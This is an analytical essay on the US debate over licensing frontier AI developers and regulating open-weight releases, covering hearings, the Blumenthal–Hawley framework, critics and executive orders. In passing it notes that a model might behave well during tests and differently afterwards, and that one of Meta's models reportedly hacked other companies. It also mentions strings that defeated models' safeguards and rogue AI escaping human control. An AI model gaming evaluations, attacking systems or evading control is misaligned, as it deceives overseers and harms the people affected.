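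The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators at the hearing, Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency, but supporting an agency is not the same as supporting licences. Graham and Welch asked for both an agency and licences. Booker talked mostly about the many agencies that regulate cars, and Durbin about whether Congress could keep up.

### The July witnesses on testing and licences

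Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House shortly before the hearing on 25 July. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of that hearing, he listed rules he thought the two parties were coming to agree on. He began with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, followed by testing and audits, preferably by a new public body. He wanted the hearing to help turn general principles into enforceable law.

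Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for tests instead of licences. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, and that the testers should include outside experts and government specialists in national security. If a public authority could keep a failing model off the market, the tests would amount to a deployment licence. Amodei had no preference between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, and mainly wanted the government to act quickly.

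Amodei based his argument on Anthropic's forecast about biological weapons, on which Seger and colleagues also relied. After six months of work with biosecurity experts, the company had found that AI tools could supply some of the knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wanted rules in place by 2025 or 2026, before models could supply the rest. He also acknowledged that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without reliable measurements an elaborate regulatory system would only be a rubber stamp.

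Bengio directly called for people and organisations to be licensed. They would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and would have to allow independent audits, and regulators would restrict systems whose risks were unacceptable. He calculated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI, one acting outside human control, perhaps a hundred times less likely to appear. He did not explain the figure at the hearing, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it with much confidence.

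Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency, but had more confidence in recalls. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the government would remove it from the market until its maker could show that the system would never do so again. He doubted that any agency could match the money going into AI. According to figures he had seen, companies trying to build AGI were receiving about $10 billion a month. The threat of a recall would give them a reason to spend some of that money on understanding their own systems.

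Amodei also wanted a way to recall or modify models, because he expected at least one to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe. Blumenthal remembered from his time as attorney general that many consumers ignored recalls of ordinary products. A recall of published weights would probably work even less well, since some people might have downloaded the model for the abilities that prompted the recall.

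### The July witnesses on releasing weights

Bengio raised the subject of open models early, in answer to a question about elections. Companies had agreed to watermark their models' output so that software could recognise it, he said, but people who ran open models did not have to cooperate. They could also take a model that might have cost a hundred million dollars to train and cheaply fine-tune it to act as an internet troll. At first he told the senators that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio said that one immediate fix would be "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could do something about this because very few companies were able to make such models.

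Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked about open models. He granted that they could be an extraordinary resource, but cited a group that had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a version expressly for nonconsensual sexual material. He also recalled the letter he and Hawley had sent to Meta in June. In his view, Meta had released the first LLaMA without much consideration of risk, and it had then leaked. Llama 2, announced a week before the hearing, came with more documentation of safety work, but Blumenthal suspected that business decisions were driving the company. Meta had no representative on any of the three panels.

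Bengio said he had been a staunch advocate of open source throughout his career and still thought it was great for science. He objected only to the tiny minority of releases that could be dangerous. For these he now described a rule less drastic than a halt, under which governments would define which systems were dangerous, revise the definition as the technology changed, and make sure developers evaluated future models very carefully before releasing them. In principle, an open-weight release could pass such an evaluation. But he also repeated Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

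Bengio was unusual in worrying about universities as well as companies. A university could rarely afford to train a very large model, but it might publish code that a rich and malicious person could use to train one. He wanted universities to set up ethics boards to review AI research, as they already did for biology and medicine. A licence for companies would not address the risk from universities, because an academic can publish a dangerous method without publishing any weights.

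Amodei was more careful than Bengio to say which models concerned him. He thought the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their risks. He said the risks of the open models released so far were relatively limited, and he was not sure he had an objection to them. He worried about developers releasing larger ones, because after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands".

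Amodei did not ask Congress to forbid such releases. He said there might be ways to publish a model that made its safeguards harder to get around, and that advocates of open release should be challenged to find them. He also objected to the term "open source", which he associated with small developers working quickly. The models he had in mind came from large companies that had spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and he thought those companies should have different obligations. His argument about control is sound regardless of who makes it, but Anthropic sold hosted access to its models, so it had little to lose from a rule that was hard to meet without hosting.

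Russell wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it and to that model's origin. He was unsure who should be liable, but thought the publisher bore some responsibility. He compared a careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. If a customer bought several pounds and made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the seller. The comparison assumes that a model is about as dangerous as bomb material, which Amodei had just said was not true of the open models then available.

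Earlier, Russell had suggested a way to control AI even if malicious people had the software. Computers generally run any program their owners load unless security software blocks it. He proposed reversing this, so that a computer would run a program only with proof that it was safe. Evading the control would mean developing different hardware, at a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. In theory, this would limit what people could do even with leaked weights. But it would require changing nearly every computer in the world and finding a way to prove that a program is safe, so it was hardly an alternative to licensing in 2023.

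### The framework, clause by clause

Blumenthal and Hawley set out their own proposal in one page of principles. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates it to 7 September. Miller (2023) reported in *Transcript* that the subcommittee met again five days later to hear Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

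Under the framework text published by the U.S. Senate, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed general-purpose models that were "sophisticated", with GPT-4 given as the example, or if their models served high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. The licensing requirements would include giving the body information about the models and maintaining programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents.

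This clause is headed as a licensing regime, but the first duty it lists is to register. The senators probably meant the body to be able to refuse a licence, since the requirements come with conditions and the body could audit "companies seeking licenses". But they did not write that a company without a licence must stop work, or that the body could revoke a licence, a power Graham and Altman had wanted. The clause could therefore be read as either a real licensing scheme or a register with some extra duties.

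The company would apparently hold the licence and provide information about its models in return. It would need a testing programme, but the framework does not require any model to pass a test. Altman and Amodei had both asked for tests that could block a model's public release. A developer could comply with the wording of the framework by testing a model thoroughly, recording alarming results and releasing the model anyway, unless the rules on risk management prevented this.

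The senators' choice of GPT-4 as an example is surprising. It had been available since March, and Altman had told Hirono that he did not want licences for what existing models could do. The framework would have covered OpenAI's current product immediately.

The second category, models used in high-risk situations, resembles Montgomery's approach, but the duty would fall on the model's developer as well as on the company using it. It is unclear whether a small firm that published a model for recognising objects in photographs would have to register if a customer adapted it to recognise faces. The framework has no exemption for small companies, researchers or open-source projects, all of which Altman had asked Congress to protect. However, it refers only to companies, so a university or a group of volunteers might not have been covered.

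The oversight body would audit applicants and cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body would also report on technical developments and the economic effects of AI, including effects on employment. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which would reduce the danger of industry capture that Hawley and Marcus had both raised in May. The framework includes nothing about the budget or scientific expertise that Blumenthal had thought an agency would need.

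**Liability.** The oversight body could take action against AI companies, and private individuals could sue them, when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that a court would recognise. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. It would also prohibit some existing harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and interference in elections. *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the right to sue could bring a spate of lawsuits.

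Hawley had proposed this remedy in May as a substitute for an agency. The framework included both, which may explain why a senator so suspicious of regulators supported a licensing regime. It did not settle the question Russell had raised about published models. If a stranger removes a model's safeguards and uses it to harm someone, the victim might sue the stranger, the developer that released the weights, or both. The clause mentions both "perpetrators" and "companies" but does not indicate how to divide the blame between them.

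Under the framework's export clause, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross violations of human rights. This clause comes closest to a rule about weights, but the senators did not define "advanced" or "transfer". Anyone in China can download weights that an American company has put on a public website, so if publishing counts as a transfer, the clause could prevent the open release of any advanced model, however carefully its developer had tested it. Publishing would be unaffected if a transfer means a sale or delivery to a particular recipient.

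The framework's transparency rules would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that deploy it. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents. An open-weight developer could meet most of these duties as easily as anyone else, and could give researchers more than an API would. Watermarking would be harder, since Bengio had warned that people running open models would not all obey the rules.

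**Consumers and children.** Companies that deploy AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to install "safety brakes". In July, Blumenthal had used this phrase, which he credited to Microsoft, to mean the ability to shut down an out-of-control AI system. The framework's examples are much milder: telling people when AI is making a decision about them, and letting them ask for a human review. People would also control how their personal data is used, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits. A duty to be able to shut a model down would have been very hard to reconcile with publishing its weights, but the duties listed in the framework would fall on whoever used the model to make decisions, wherever the weights came from.

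### The missing definitions

The framework contains no numerical threshold. Altman had offered the senators a choice between computation and capability, but they adopted neither, so the boundary depends on the word "sophisticated" and one example, GPT-4. On the narrowest reading, a model would have to be about as good as GPT-4 to need registration. A broader reading might include LLaMA, also a general-purpose model, which had worried both senators enough that they wrote to Meta.

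They also did not define "deployment", although the testing duty depends on it. If it means offering a service to customers, a company that only publishes weights might never deploy anything. If it means making a model widely available, publishing weights would count, and the developer would have to finish its tests first. Even then, it is unclear how the word would apply to Meta's original plan to give LLaMA to approved researchers, whose copies soon spread to the public.

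The framework does not mention open release, although Jason Matheny of RAND, Bengio and the senators' own letter to Meta had all raised the subject. The senators may have omitted it deliberately, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with open-source developers, or they may have left it for the eventual bill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that, according to news reports, the framework was expected to form the basis of legislation, and that licensing AI developers would first require definitions of the key elements.

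## The case against licensing from defenders of open release

Researchers who favoured open release had been arguing against licences for three months when Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in September 2023. Jeremy Howard wrote the longest critique, which began as a "red team" review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, meant to find ways their plan could fail. He came to think that a licence could cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent.

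### Access to the full model

Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can build a general-purpose model that can't be misused, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But staff at the company that runs the service would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to help build the next one, so Howard expected their lead to grow.

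Everyone without full access to the models would then want it. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, which large companies and most governments could afford, and he expected other people to obtain weights through theft, bribery or blackmail. He argued that rich organisations and criminals would have the most powerful technology in the world, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service. He compared this to undoing the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

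Howard accepted, for the sake of argument, the premise of licensing's supporters that AI could become more powerful than anything before it. That possibility was their main concern, and it worried him too. If AI instead stopped improving, he wrote, unnecessary regulation would be a shame, but "we can live with that".

Anderljung and colleagues had admitted that licences could centralise power. They answered partly that regulation moves power from private companies to governments, which are accountable to the public. This did not reassure Howard, who thought a licensing board that decided who could build the technology might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

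A better reply is that publishing weights removes only one source of unequal power. A company with a thousand times as many computers as another can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Howard also counted on well-meaning people to outnumber the others and use the full model to protect everyone. That is plausible for computer security, where one person's fix can protect millions of users, but less so for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether advanced models would help attackers or defenders more, and Howard's case depends heavily on the answer.

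### Enforcement and falling costs

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University raised the more practical objection that a malicious developer can train a model without applying for a licence. To catch such developers, a government might require data centres to report customers who use a lot of computing power. But hardware and training methods keep improving, so training a model of any given ability takes less computing power each year. The government would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries.

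Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition program to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which its developers had trained on 384 specialised processors in 60 days. They estimated that this would cost less than $1 million. The rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for each processor, give a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though they noted that bulk buyers usually pay less. Both estimates are far below Howard's figure of $100 million for GPT-4. However, Falcon was less capable than GPT-4, so its cost is weak evidence of how many people could afford to train a frontier model.

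Kapoor and Narayanan granted that a licence only for models above a compute threshold might be more feasible, but they thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time", after which too many people could afford such models for anyone to police them.

Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen the problem of falling costs. They suggested that a compute threshold could fall automatically as newer models did better on standard tests with the same computation. The rule would then keep applying at the same level of ability, but it would cover more developers each year, as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted. If the threshold instead rose with the frontier, regulators would have few developers to watch, but developers would eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as last year's without a licence.

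Supporters of licensing can still reply that a delay of a few years is worthwhile, though it would accomplish little if nobody used it to prepare. Bengio and colleagues wanted licensing of exceptionally capable systems to last only until adequate protections were ready. If companies that make DNA started screening their orders during that time, for example, a model that could design a pathogen would be less dangerous when it became cheap.

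Howard went further and argued that volunteers could defeat any control on computing power. The processors used to train models are also used for video games, and people had already lent their home computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home. He concluded that enforcing a rule on development would mean watching every personal computer. But he admitted that a volunteer effort on that scale would be hard to organise, and his argument would have been much stronger with an example of volunteers matching the best companies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, noted that frontier models usually need large data centres, whose owners could notice an unreported training run.

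The claim that nobody could enforce a licence is in some tension with the claim that it would give a few companies control of AI, because a licence that has no effect on who builds models can hardly shut out competitors. Howard's account suggests how both could be partly true. Honest companies and universities would obey the rule, while thieves and foreign governments would not, so the licence would reduce competition without stopping the people it was designed to stop. This worry is coherent, but it depends on enforcement being only partly effective.

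### Rules for uses instead of models

If controlling models does not work, governments can regulate how people use them. Montgomery of IBM had asked the Senate for such rules. Howard made a more philosophical case for them. He argued that a model is only a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it does nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. Since a model cannot cause harm without being used, he wrote, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

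Under Howard's alternative, a person who misused a model would be liable. The maker usually would not be, unless it had been negligent or had clearly contributed to the harm. People would have to disclose plans to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks and audits first. Governments would also protect the infrastructure itself. For example, they could secure benchtop DNA printers to stop criminals from using them to make a pathogen. Howard thought that securing all those printers would be a big job, but a much smaller and less intrusive one than restricting the world's computers.

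Anderljung and colleagues agreed that such protections were useful, but thought that rules for particular industries would miss criminals and hostile governments. The pathogen rules they cited as a precedent are also a counterexample to Howard's point about development. A pathogen in a locked freezer harms nobody, but the law regulates whoever keeps it because someone could steal it. Howard would probably reply that a pathogen has few good uses and a general-purpose model has many. That is a reason to be more reluctant to restrict the model, but it doesn't show that development is harmless.

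Publishing weights does not fit neatly into either of Howard's categories, development and use. The publisher has finished training the model and may never use it, but has let strangers use it. Under Howard's exception for negligence, a court might hold the publisher responsible for ignoring an obvious danger. His alternative could therefore also discourage some open releases, but only through fear of lawsuits.

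### What outsiders do with open models

In October 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered signatures for a short *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; his colleague Joelle Pineau; Narayanan; the AI researcher Andrew Ng; and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral. They acknowledged that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

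The statement does not mention licences. Its signatories warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition, but they also wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems. They said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. LeCun's signature is good evidence that he opposed confining advanced AI to a few companies, but signing was compatible with supporting a licence that allowed open releases.

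Programmers have long argued that public scrutiny makes open software, such as the Linux operating system that runs most websites, more secure. Howard quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton who expected the same benefit from open models, and he contrasted this with "security through obscurity", the discredited practice of relying on secrecy to protect a system. The best reply, from Seger and colleagues, is that flaws in a model often have no simple fix. Both sides could be right about different flaws. An outsider who discovers that a model writes insecure code helps everyone who uses it, but discovering a way to remove its safeguards may help criminals more.

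Kapoor and Narayanan were also worried about monoculture, the dependence of many products on one model. Thousands of apps already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in it could exploit them all. Every employer in an industry might reject the same applicant because they all used the same hiring software. And if most people talked to chatbots from a few companies, those companies would have great influence over which opinions seemed acceptable. Having more developers would help with the last two problems but might help less with security, since the strings of characters that defeated two open models also worked on three companies' private ones.

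Open models are valuable to researchers, who can examine and change them. Howard observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had justified building dangerous technology by saying that safety researchers needed access to the best models. He thought that if this was a good reason to build the models, it was also a good reason to let other people study them. But this argument supports giving access to researchers, not to everyone. A licence could require a developer to let outside experts examine its weights under secure conditions, although the developer or the government would then choose its own critics.

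Businesses want the weights so that they can adapt models and keep their data private. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen and 38,000 of Mistral's. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' details to anyone, while the user of a hosted service has to trust the company's promise of confidentiality. The number of modified versions shows that many people have found open models useful, but not that they needed a frontier model. A smaller one below the licensing threshold would probably have been enough for many of them.

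### Who would gain from a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that lobbying for licences could itself "be seen as regulatory capture". If the lobbying succeeded, they expected AI companies to gain even more influence over policy, because the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. Howard pointed out that the paper he was criticising had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google.

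There is fairly good evidence that the leading companies would benefit from licensing. Applying for a licence costs money however many customers a company has, so the burden is lighter for a large one. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, added that large companies can afford to spend more time with officials and can help design requirements that newcomers will struggle to meet. Carpenter and Ezell expected large laboratories to cope best with intensive reporting, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff to document how they assessed catastrophic risks. Altman had told the Senate much the same, so he wanted to spare smaller developers.

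A threshold would protect small companies that stayed below it. Meta, which was larger and richer than OpenAI, had the most to lose from a strict rule about weights. Whether a company sold access to its models or published them therefore mattered more in this dispute than its size. The commentator in AI Frontiers made this point about regulation generally. A company that keeps its weights private controls what happens to them, so it can more easily comply with licences, export controls and uncertain liability rules.

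It is much harder to show that companies asked for licences because licensing would benefit them. Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both called for licences, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts, and the commentator in AI Frontiers wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for licences and export controls. But an executive who sincerely feared advanced AI would have said the same things in public as one who wanted to keep out competitors. Internal documents might reveal the companies' motives, but the critics did not produce any.

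Licensing also had supporters with nothing to sell, including Marcus, Bengio and Russell, who all told the Senate that they wanted official approval or licences. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey in which 70% did. This support makes it unlikely that the companies simply invented the demand, though they may still have acted out of self-interest. The accusation of self-interest also applies to their opponents, since Meta and Mistral, whose employees signed Mozilla's statement, wanted to keep publishing models.

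A licensing scheme that began with good motives could still fall under the industry's influence later. Anderljung and colleagues suggested consulting independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. These ordinary precautions would help with favouritism, but the regulator would still depend on the companies for most of its knowledge of frontier models.

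### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Marcus had proposed a regulator like the FDA, and Anderljung and colleagues had compared a deployment licence to the approval of a drug. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who had written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison by asking what makes drug approval possible. They took no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines, and they were not campaigning for open release.

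Carpenter and Ezell used the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must test a product before taking the next step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Drug companies test more thoroughly under this system than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than they are. They also try to keep the regulator's trust, since most of their future profit will come from drugs it has not yet approved. A rule that requires testing but gives the regulator no veto creates neither incentive.

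This works under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacked in 2024:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product to approve | A molecule similar enough from one patient to the next for researchers to pool results | A model whose behaviour changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools |
| Organisations the regulator can identify | A manageable number of companies, with staff who deal with the regulator | Well-known leading developers, but many less visible businesses that adapt and deploy their models |
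| Risks that tests can measure | Known harms, such as liver damage, whose probability trials can estimate | Harms that may never have happened before, with no established warning signs |
| Testing the regulator can observe | Trials that the regulator knows about and outside scientists help to design | Tests that developers may not report, or even record in detail |
| Development and sale that are hard to hide | Insurers and doctors who deal mainly in recognised products | Large training runs that data centres could detect, but smaller or foreign projects that they might miss |

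Open weights make several of these problems worse. A business that downloads a model may change its risks without the expertise to test it again, and the regulator may not know that the business exists. Carpenter and Ezell wrote that it would be especially difficult to check deployers' compliance when weights are published. Hosted models carry a risk of theft, because a model that fails its tests may be very attractive to thieves, whereas hardly anyone tries to steal a drug that fails its trials. This risk supports licensing development as well as deployment, so not all of Carpenter and Ezell's analysis helps the opponents of licensing.

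Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles were enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, measuring the risk. The FDA can estimate how often a drug damages the liver by looking at thousands of patients, but nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe through repeated trials. AI developers rely partly on red teams, which can only test for problems they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

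The FDA also does not always get the evidence it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. A new AI regulator would probably have more trouble than an established one like the FDA. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, argued that officials cannot apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" consistently until somebody decides what it means in practice.

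These are mostly reasons to delay licensing, and Anderljung and colleagues had already said that regulators would first need good tests and expert staff. Carpenter and Ezell insisted that their argument was not "an impossibility result". Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and the trials, the professions and the law developed together. Regulators might similarly learn from lighter AI rules how to run a stricter scheme. But Carpenter and Ezell cautioned that when the danger is a catastrophe, the lesson may come too late to be useful.

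### Licences that would allow publication

Some of these objections would apply even if licensed developers could publish their weights. A secret laboratory could still ignore the licensing rules, tests would be no more reliable, and the paperwork would still fall hardest on small companies. People who want to regulate only the uses of AI would object to any licence for a model. But the losses to outside researchers, businesses and private users would come mainly from a licence that kept weights private, although the expense of any licence might also discourage a few releases.

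Howard's argument about power belongs partly in each group. If a developer published a licensed model, its staff would no longer have much better access to the model than the public, but the licensing board would still decide who could build one. Howard did not expect a regulator to allow publication. He wrote that an open model could never offer the same guarantees as an approved private one, even if a company trained both in exactly the same way, because users could fine-tune the open model for anything they liked. This is true of a guarantee against every misuse, but Anderljung and colleagues were asking about severe risks to public safety, a lower standard that a weaker open model might meet.

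Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1%. By July 2025, Meta, one of the main publishers of open models, no longer sounded as if such systems were decades away. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight", though Meta had reasons to say so because it was spending heavily on building it.

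### Meta's retreat and partial return

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg said that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as widely as possible, but that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Two years earlier, his chief AI scientist had signed a statement that called openness an antidote. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that, on a call with investors the day *Personal Superintelligence* was published, he acknowledged a possible shift but played down its importance.

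He had now accepted the main claim of Seger and colleagues, that a model could be too dangerous to publish, but not that a government should make the decision. Commercial reasons may also have mattered, since a company that publishes the weights of a model it spent billions on gives its competitors something valuable.

OpenAI moved a little in the other direction. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before its more capable GPT-5, which it kept private. The commentator in AI Frontiers thought the two companies were converging on the same policy of releasing weaker models openly and keeping their best ones private. The commentator objected that this would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI because of risks that nobody had demonstrated, and argued that governments should allow powerful open models by default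 and restrict one only if its risk was unacceptable and could not be reduced more cheaply.

The commentator would still, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record their reasons for releasing the model. These requirements are quite close to the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to veto a release, since a developer could meet all the commentator's requirements and then publish the weights without permission.

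Mozilla also supported both openness and some regulation. In March 2024, it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in asking the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla 2024). A later petition, the Mozilla Foundation's *Add Your Name*, called for open-source collaboration with safeguards against misuse, and for enforceable regulation instead of self-regulation. Its supporters could accept many legal duties for developers without accepting licensing.

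Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Meta's engineers had compressed the model to less than 20 gigabytes so that it could run on a personal computer. Reports disagreed about whether Meta would also release Muse Spark, its more powerful model. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) said the company planned to release the weights of a version of it within weeks, while Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) said it would remain closed. Both could be right if Meta meant to publish a modified version and keep the original closed.

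Zuckerberg made an argument similar to Howard's in a 6,500-word essay published the same day. As The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported, he warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence, and said that most other labs were building AI for large institutions. He also defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Competitors can also use distillation to catch up with a hosted model, even if its developer never releases the weights.

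Zuckerberg's critics were divided. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable, and wanted governments to help bring about a pause. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models were important, partly because people need them to defend voting systems and other public services against AI-assisted attacks. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models, even fully open ones.

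## The case for reporting and monitoring instead of licensing

Governments knew very little about the models at the center of the licensing debate. Some researchers and officials therefore wanted governments to find out what companies were building first, and to restrict the release of weights only if there was evidence that releasing them increased the danger.

### A registry of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued for the first step, registration, in July 2023, the same month *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Gillian Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They complained that officials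 knew only what the companies chose to disclose, and that the companies could only guess what their competitors had.

Under the proposal, anyone who developed a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would have to describe its size, training methods, data and known abilities to a government office. The descriptions would be confidential, unlike those in the public database that the European Union was then planning. Developers would keep the weights and the training data. At first they would have no other new duties, since existing laws already prohibited many of the worst things people might do with a model.

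Hadfield and colleagues also wanted to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask developers for proof of registration. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration, which would have much the same effect as losing a licence. But the office would judge the disclosure rather than the model's safety, so a developer that truthfully reported that its model could help someone make a weapon would have met the registry's requirements.

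Such a developer could also publish the weights, unless some other law prevented it. If the developer later lost its registration, anyone still using a downloaded copy would presumably be breaking the law, but the government would have great difficulty finding them.

Kapoor and Narayanan objected to licensing partly because malicious developers would not apply. Those developers might not register either, but Hadfield and colleagues thought that if honest companies could comply easily, police could treat a refusal to register as a reason to investigate. That works only if the government has another way to learn about unregistered models. The same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government do this by tracking data centres that could train frontier models efficiently and requiring checks on customers who used large amounts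 of computing power.

Hadfield and colleagues called registration a foundation for licensing where it turned out to be needed, such as for models that might manage the power grid. Officials who ran a registry would acquire some of the expertise that Anderljung and colleagues considered a precondition for licences. Both groups cited the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, Hadfield and colleagues as an example of registration and Anderljung and colleagues as a model for a development licence. Someone who feared a licensing board, as Howard did, could reasonably see the registry as the first step towards one.

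Hadfield returned to the idea in 2024 in *AI Model Registries*, written with McKernon, Glasser and one other researcher. The paper specified that developers should report a model before deploying it publicly. The timing matters more for published weights than for a hosted service, because the government can't do much once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 put part of this approach into effect under the Defense Production Act, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of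 such threats closely resembled those of Anderljung and colleagues but left out disinformation. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against harmful uses.

Companies that were developing these models, or intended to, had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their training activities, including plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
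- who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and computer security protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need nearly twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice. The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

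A company that planned to publish its weights could comply with all of this by reporting its plans and test results and explaining that it was protecting the weights only until their release. The reporting clause gave officials no power to refuse permission, so a company might have reported an alarming test result and then published the model anyway.

Biden's order left open how the government should handle published weights. It stated that they could bring substantial benefits for innovation but also substantial security risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. The department was to ask what might happen when people fine-tuned the models or removed their safeguards, how open models helped research, and what voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage the risks.

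President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A June 2026 order again brought the government into contact with frontier developers, but only on a voluntary basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order as stopping short of formal licensing or any requirement for advance clearance.

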